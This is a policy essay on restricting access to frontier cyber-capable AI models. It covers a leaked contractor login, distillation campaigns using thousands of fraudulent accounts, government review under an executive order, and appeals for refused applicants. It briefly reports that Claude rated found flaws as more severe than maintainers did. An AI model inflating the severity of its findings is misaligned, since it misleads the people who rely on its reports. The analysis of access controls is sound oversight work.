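If Bloomberg's account is right, the restriction failed because a contractor's login reached a model it shouldn't have, and other people could use the login. Nobody in the group had to pose as a partner, so Anthropic's judgement of its partner companies wasn't the problem. Monitoring also failed to limit the damage, since the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

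In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), the security expert Jake Williams argues that if Mythos were as dangerous as Anthropic's marketing implied, it would be wildly irresponsible not to have world-class anomaly detection. The criticism is fair, but this group's requests were harmless, so a monitor that looks for exploits would have had nothing to flag. To notice the group, Anthropic would have had to check who was logging in and from where.

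David Lindner, security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. He also said China must already have breached the model, but this was a guess.

If 4,000 people have access and each year 1 in 1,000 of them shares a login or loses it to a thief, the provider should expect four leaks a year. Noticing each leak in one day instead of two weeks would reduce outsiders' use from 56 days a year to four. Cutting the number of users to about 290 would achieve the same reduction but exclude thousands of defenders.

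Anthropic's later limits on team size and its login rules make such leaks less likely. When it reviews an organisation, Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the capability to others or compel the organisation to hand over its access.

Constrained products, whose customers can't direct the model, also limit what a thief can do with a stolen login. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products of this kind. A thief with a login to one might get suggested patches but couldn't simply ask for an exploit. The thief may still learn about flaws in the victim's own code, so the login is still worth protecting.

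### Thousands of accounts acting together

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The alleged purpose was distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations, and none of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check the account records.

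These campaigns were about copying a model, not about hacking or weapons. They still matter for access control because a successful copy could become a substitute that the original provider can't restrict. They also show how little each account needs to do. Accounts averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

An attacker's use of many accounts can also help the provider. Suppose an attacker runs 200 accounts, and the screen has a 1% chance of flagging each one in a given week. It will flag about two a week, and if the provider treats every account separately, the attacker simply replaces them. But the chance of flagging at least one each week is 87%, and if a reviewer can connect that account to the other 199, one investigation can end the whole operation.

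The same arithmetic applies to 200 students who share a university network. If the screen wrongly flags 1% of legitimate accounts each week, there is an 87% chance that it flags at least one of the students in a given week. A connection between accounts is therefore a good reason to review them together, but not to ban them all.

### Sharing warnings between providers

An attacker refused by one company can try another. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success, ten independent attempts at each of three companies give him an 84% chance of gaining access at least once. If the first company to catch him with a forged document warns the other two, he loses most of those attempts.

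OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share some information through the Frontier Model Forum to help detect distillation that breaks their terms of service, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They have a strong commercial reason to cooperate. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* reports that US authorities estimate such distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year. The companies have less to gain commercially from warning a rival about a criminal who applied for access to a cyber model.

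Sharing the names of blocked users mainly harms those whom a provider has judged wrongly. In the earlier example, a provider with an independent second check blocked 86 attackers and 100 legitimate users. If it shared all 186 names, the 100 legitimate users could lose access everywhere. A second company might also treat a shared name as confirmation of its own weak suspicion, although both could rest on the same mistake.

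Banks have had this problem with fraud warnings. Many British banks share them through an organisation called Cifas, where a warning can stay on file for six years. People wrongly marked by a bank have lost their accounts and then struggled to open new ones elsewhere.

AI companies could reduce the harm from sharing names by doing so only when they have strong evidence, such as a forged document, and by deleting old warnings. For large campaigns, they could often share a description of the pattern without naming anyone. This protects privacy better, but each company has to find the accounts itself.

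Governments may want the warnings too. Axios reports that a memo President Trump signed in June ordered a partnership by October between frontier AI companies and national security agencies, and that protecting models from distillation was among the issues it covered. If companies passed customers' names to those agencies, a false warning could harm someone much more than losing an account would.

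### When another model will do

Restricting one model keeps a capability from attackers only while no unrestricted model offers it. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, put the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

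If AISI's range applied to Mythos Preview, an open model with similar cyber skills would arrive between August and November 2026. Anthropic expected a somewhat longer wait. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reports that, around the start of June, the company thought such skills could become more common within six to 12 months, or roughly December 2026 to June 2027. A stolen login or a rival's unrestricted release could end Mythos Preview's lead sooner.

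Some critics doubt that there was a lead. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, writes that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results.

The best answer to them is AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-stage attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for giving defenders early access, cites this finding. Mozilla also found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two versions of Firefox differ and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

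The critics may still be right about many individual flaws. When Anthropic retested the flaws that had led to the government's June order, weaker models found them too. Restricting the strongest model therefore does little to prevent simple exploits, but it can delay someone who needs help with a long, complicated attack.

Restricting a model also becomes less useful as the model ages. Once an open model matches Mythos Preview, vetting people for Mythos Preview mostly inconveniences honest users. A newer model such as Mythos 5.2 may still be far enough ahead of open models to justify vetting.

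### The defenders' head start

Even a few months' lead could help if defenders use it to fix the flaws attackers would otherwise find. Anthropic gives this as the reason for Project Glasswing.

The argument assumes that defenders find the same flaws as attackers, that developers fix them before a substitute appears, and that users install the fixes. A failure at any step leaves the flaw open:

Share of flaws closed in time = share found × share fixed × share of users who update

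If defenders find 80% of the flaws, developers fix 40% of those in time, and 70% of users update, the head start closes only 22% of the openings. Finding every flaw would raise this to 28%, while fixing every flaw that defenders find would raise it to 56%.

Anthropic publishes figures for the open-source software it scans. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the number of reports and fixes in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

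| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more.

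Many of the November reports were recent, so it is too early to expect fixes for all of them. But even if all 629 fixes were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about six in ten of those flaws would still have no known fix more than five months later, which is roughly the length of the whole lead.

In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, which seems to contradict these figures. That average probably covered only flaws that maintainers had already fixed. The project was about six weeks old, so the average couldn't have included a flaw that takes six months to fix.

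The fix rate for real flaws is probably higher than 12%. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic can miss those fixes. It also sent maintainers 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some describe flaws that don't exist. However, the dashboard lists a flaw as fixed once the maintainer releases a patch, even if users haven't installed it.

Anthropic's records are also in doubt. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 421 fixes listed on Anthropic's dashboard but only 202 in its public ledger of individual flaws. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check this discrepancy.

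He also found that Claude had overrated the severity of the flaws. Of those that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. This makes Anthropic's discoveries less impressive, but it also means maintainers have fewer urgent flaws to fix before attackers catch up.

The head start works better for organisations that own the code they scan. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the Firefox flaws it found. Businesses that used Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic says they were this fast because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects often depend on volunteers. But those businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, so their success isn't evidence that defenders need early access to a restricted model.

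The largest group of flaws is the at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that Project Glasswing's partners found in their own systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security. It is also the hardest group to assess, because Help Net Security gives no figure for how many the partners fixed. Anthropic has to keep the details of unfixed flaws secret, but it could publish the number of fixes, which would be a far better measure of whether the head start is working than the number of discoveries.

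Finding more flaws won't help much while the people who fix them are overloaded. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic plans to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed. In August it offered $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security. Claude can draft a patch, but a volunteer still has to find time to review it.

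A lead of four to seven months gives much less protection in biology. Scientists knew which virus they were working against and developed COVID-19 vaccines at record speed, but almost eleven months still passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first approval of a fully tested vaccine in the West.

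## Who sets the criteria and corrects mistakes

If Anthropic wrongly refuses the penetration tester's firm, the firm can apply again, but Anthropic will judge the second application too. Anthropic also decided to restrict access to the model and what evidence a testing firm must show. Until June 2026, AI companies made nearly all such decisions in the United States. Since then, the federal government has also had a say in which models companies hold back and who gets them first.

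### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

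Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. A participating developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to its first outside users. The developer and the government jointly select these users, called trusted partners.

The 30-day limit applies only to the government's head start. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have a model before the public does. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model whose main danger is in biology falls outside it.

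The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. As is standard in executive orders, it also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a hospital left off the list of trusted partners couldn't sue under it. The order does direct officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Company programmes have trouble reaching these kinds of organisations.

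NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the benchmark as a sturdier basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order. The usual alternative is to measure the computing power used in training. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says a developer can calculate this before training starts, but can also stay just under the limit or add dangerous skills later with little computing power. A good benchmark would be more accurate, but a developer can't predict a model's result if the benchmark is secret.

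The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark misses dangerous models or flags harmless ones, nobody outside the government could tell.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the unpublished framework

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. On 26 June, with the framework unfinished, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers instead of the public. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress.

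Accounts differ on how much the government decided. In its launch note, OpenAI says only that it had told the government who was taking part, but O'Brien reports that the administration had to approve each customer. OpenAI objected that this kind of process shouldn't "become the long-term default". It also said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. Axios reported on 8 July, 12 days later, that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

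Also on 26 June, the government allowed more than 100 American organisations to use Mythos 5, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). De Mooy notes that officials published no criteria for choosing them.

The White House announced that it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for it to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the large companies had read the framework, while most open-source developers had not. The large companies could therefore prepare for rules that smaller competitors had never seen. The framework was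 still secret on 13 October, and it wasn't clear whether it lets companies share models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

In October the government also became involved in choosing individual users, through the joint reviews for Anthropic's Specialized Access that CNA describes. Officials probably know more than an AI company does about who is responsible for a power grid or an interbank payment network. It isn't clear who makes the final decision if officials and Anthropic disagree.

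### If the company decides

The company that built a model knows the most about what the model can do and holds the logs of how people use it. The company can also change a bad rule within days. It wants customers, which gives it a reason not to refuse people needlessly but may also make it too lenient.

Axios claims that Anthropic and OpenAI have become "kingmakers" in cybersecurity because they decide which defenders get the best tools. This was a fair description in the spring of 2026. Organisations spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and in early June the company expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments.

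The claim is weaker now that Anthropic publishes what evidence it wants from applicants and a firm it refuses can apply to OpenAI or Google. Axios suggested watching whether approved users would achieve things that others couldn't match. Project Glasswing's partners have found many flaws, but nobody seems to have compared them with similar organisations that lacked access.

Anthropic still has a conflict of interest, because it sells Claude Security and also decides whether a rival security company may build a product on Claude with fewer safeguards. A refusal might be justified, but the rival cannot ask anyone neutral to review it.

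### If the government decides

A government can use classified intelligence about attackers that companies may never see. It can also apply one rule to every company, so an attacker refused by one provider can't turn to another. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the country's lead in AI.

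There is a good argument for some secrecy. If the NSA published its benchmark, adversaries would learn which capabilities worry it, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. De Mooy accepts that technical details should stay classified, but points to the export rules for encryption, which stated the key lengths that triggered controls while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could also keep the test questions secret and still disclose how many models they have reviewed and how an organisation becomes a trusted partner.

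On expertise, the NSA is strong in cybersecurity, but the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, is small. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues that its $15 million budget is too little to assess models systematically, and that it needs at least $100 million a year. (By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.)

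Sexton also warns that regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide, while AI companies release new models every few months. In June, however, the government held back GPT-5.6 Sol for only 12 days and Fable 5 for 19. The harder problem for companies and their customers was that nobody could predict these delays. A government that also had to judge thousands of individual users might be much slower.

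The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without authority from Congress, and calls for judicial review. "Licensing" fairly describes what happened to OpenAI, which waited for the government's approval before launching Sol to the public. OpenAI could legally have refused to wait, but it had just seen Commerce force a competitor's models off the market. Still, the argument relies mainly on two cases from one month, which don't show that every later release needed approval.

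Only some of these actions had a stated legal basis. Commerce cited export control law against Anthropic, although its grounds were open to challenge, while OpenAI received only a request. Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system not authorized by statute. When a company agrees to a request, however, courts have no order to block.

The complaint about appeals is stronger. Export control rules allow an appeal within the Commerce Department, but the law exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary court review of agency actions. The voluntary framework has no published appeal process for developers or for organisations left off the list of trusted partners.

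The Center for American Progress also fears favouritism. An administration could, for example, give its own party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other party's. The evidence of favouritism is mixed. The Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic when Commerce issued its directive, and Sexton points out that GPT-5.5, which he considers similar to Fable 5, faced no such order. But the administration also delayed OpenAI, which had a better relationship with it. If officials published their reasons, it would be easier to tell whether they were responding to danger or punishing a critic.

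### If nobody controls general access

Giving everyone access to every model from the first day would prevent favouritism and leave no wrongful refusals to correct. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, makes part of this case. It warns that a regulatory choke point built with good intentions will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. It would rather have companies voluntarily share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. Its argument is against government gatekeeping and leaves companies free to use their own safeguards.

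The main objection to having no gates is that defenders would lose whatever head start they now get, and people planning biological attacks would face no check. Open access makes most sense when misuse could do only modest harm, or when an open-weight model already offers the same capability.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access. It focuses on who sets the tiers, whether they publish their criteria, and what someone denied access can do about it. It predicts fragmentation, exclusion and capture if national security officials and individual companies settle these questions without shared standards.

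Screening is already fragmented because Anthropic and OpenAI have different tiers and ask for different evidence. A firm that wants both companies' models has to pass two reviews. But separate reviews also give legitimate applicants a second chance if one provider wrongly refuses them. The provider in the earlier example wrongly refused about 10% of legitimate applicants and admitted 6% of malicious ones. If two such providers judged independently, only about 1% of legitimate applicants would be refused by both, but about 12% of malicious ones would be admitted by at least one. Companies could keep the second chance and save applicants some work by accepting the same documents but deciding separately.

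RUSI expects people outside the United States to lose access, and so far many have faced delays. Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), but it wasn't going to get the newer Mythos 5.1. The UK's AI Security Institute reportedly didn't have Mythos 5.1 either. American restrictions and months of negotiation over the type and scope of ENISA's access both contributed to its delay.

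RUSI uses "capture" to mean that a government can shape what AI companies offer because each company negotiates with it alone. OpenAI's change of plan in June fits this description. The company also gave its own reason for a phased release, saying that Sol might pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools. But Altman called the limited launch "bad news", so OpenAI probably would not have limited it without the government's request. RUSI thinks a shared standard would give companies more political weight to resist such pressure.

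### If an independent body decides

An independent body would not sell AI models or answer to an election campaign. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST, the US standards agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. It also proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before the agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and developers don't fund them. But the Defense Department funds several of them, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

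A second proposal relies on private auditors called Independent Verification Organizations, which the government would license and AI companies would pay. Sexton thinks they could protect against White House interference, but warns that they might approve whatever the companies they audit want. They would also find it harder than an agency to get classified information.

The auditors and research centres would judge models, so a refused applicant, such as a security tester, also needs someone who can examine her contracts and overrule the company. One option is for a professional body to verify each tester once and issue a credential that every provider accepts. Testers would then go through one review instead of several, but every provider would trust a forger who fooled that body.

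Common standards are easier to agree on for small groups. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts about outside evaluators, who test models for AI companies. With Google's support, they matched six types of access with seven kinds of security risk, such as stolen logins and model theft, and proposed protections for each. Evaluators may need to examine a model's internals, so their rules won't suit ordinary defenders. Defenders could still benefit from a similar agreement on what each tier allows.

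### What changed between October and December

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

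The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require independent audits of companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". This would give Commerce a clearer legal basis than it had in June. Sexton objects that the Act would not require anyone to decide whether to block a model before its release.

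Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November. The revision would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after certain incidents. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January.

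The White House has relied on a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed in September. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by the end of the year and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to monitor whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways.

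These bills and promises are about dangerous models and incidents. As far as the published summaries show, none of them would give a wrongly refused penetration tester an explanation or an appeal.

### What EU and UK rules require

The EU AI Act gives the EU's AI Office a published legal basis for requesting information about general-purpose models and evaluating them. RUSI contrasts this with the classified threshold in the American order. Under the EU's code of practice for these models, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but the code doesn't define the term.

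Those rules cover model inspection and leave companies to decide which customers to check. The developers of the most capable models must reduce serious risks, and the code of practice lists limiting access to vetted users as one way to do this. The code doesn't specify what documents a company should ask for or how it should handle a refusal. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act and apparently no rule that specifically requires AI companies to vet users.

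Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), if software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on someone, that person can usually ask for a human to review it and can contest the result. British law has similar protections. An independent bug hunter in Berlin might use this right if an automated identity check rejected her, but she would have to show that losing access affects her seriously enough. A company couldn't use the right, because it protects only individuals.

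### Safeguards against wrong decisions

Several protections could reduce mistakes whoever makes the decisions. The table compares what existing programmes offer.

| Safeguard | Anthropic | OpenAI | US framework for models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published criteria | Detailed lists of evidence | General criteria | None published |
| Deadline | Targets for two tiers, none for the highest | Unclear | 30 days for the government's early access |
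| Reasons for refusal | Unclear | Unclear | No published duty |
| Appeal | New application after seven days | New application, or contact with support after some suspensions | None published |
| Outside audit of error rates | None known | None known | None known |
| Limits on identity data | Unclear | Deletion within seven days for age checks | Unclear |

If a provider publishes its criteria, applicants can find out in advance whether they are likely to qualify, but attackers also learn what to forge. The provider should therefore publish which documents it accepts but keep its methods for spotting forgeries secret. Similarly, a reviewer who refuses an applicant because her client reference was too old can tell her that without explaining how he checks whether references are real.

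De Mooy wants the government's review of a model to have a fixed deadline, after which the developer may release it. To keep restricting the model, officials would have to name their legal authority and explain their reasons. A model that is hard to assess could therefore reach the public only because time ran out. De Mooy partly addresses this by allowing a limited delay when officials need more evidence.

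An appeal is most useful if a different person hears it and looks at new evidence. In the earlier example, the provider refused 973 legitimate applicants and about 19 malicious ones. Suppose 500 of the legitimate applicants and 10 of the malicious ones appeal. If the second reviewer correctly judges 90% of each group, he admits 450 legitimate applicants and one malicious one. That is a good result unless admitting the malicious applicant does more harm than wrongly refusing the 450 legitimate ones. If he only rereads the original file and upholds 80% of the wrongful refusals, he admits 100 legitimate applicants.

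Reapplying to Anthropic isn't a full substitute for this, because an applicant whose work the company has misunderstood may get the same answer from the same team.

An outside auditor could re-examine a random sample of refusals. In the example, about 98% of refused applicants are legitimate, so the auditor would find that nearly every refusal was a mistake, even though the same checks stopped about 19 of 20 attackers. A useful audit therefore has to report how many legitimate applicants the provider turns away and, as far as possible, how many malicious ones it admits. It should also compare refusal rates for small and large firms, and for applicants from different countries.

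The external auditors in the September accord will monitor model safety, so they may not look at refusals. De Mooy proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and what it decided. The government seems to be moving toward publishing less. Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

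Rules on identity data should limit how long a provider keeps the data, who can see it and what else it may be used for. A provider usually doesn't need to keep a copy of a passport after checking it, but it does need some record if it wants to limit repeat applications. It could store a scrambled version of the passport number, made with a secret key. This would match if the same passport appeared again but would be useless to a thief without the key.

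Passing the data to officials is harder to undo. Applicants for Anthropic's top tier presumably have to accept that the US government will see at least some of their information. A European electricity company might reasonably ask whether US officials could keep its description of the systems it plans to test, or use that description for other purposes.
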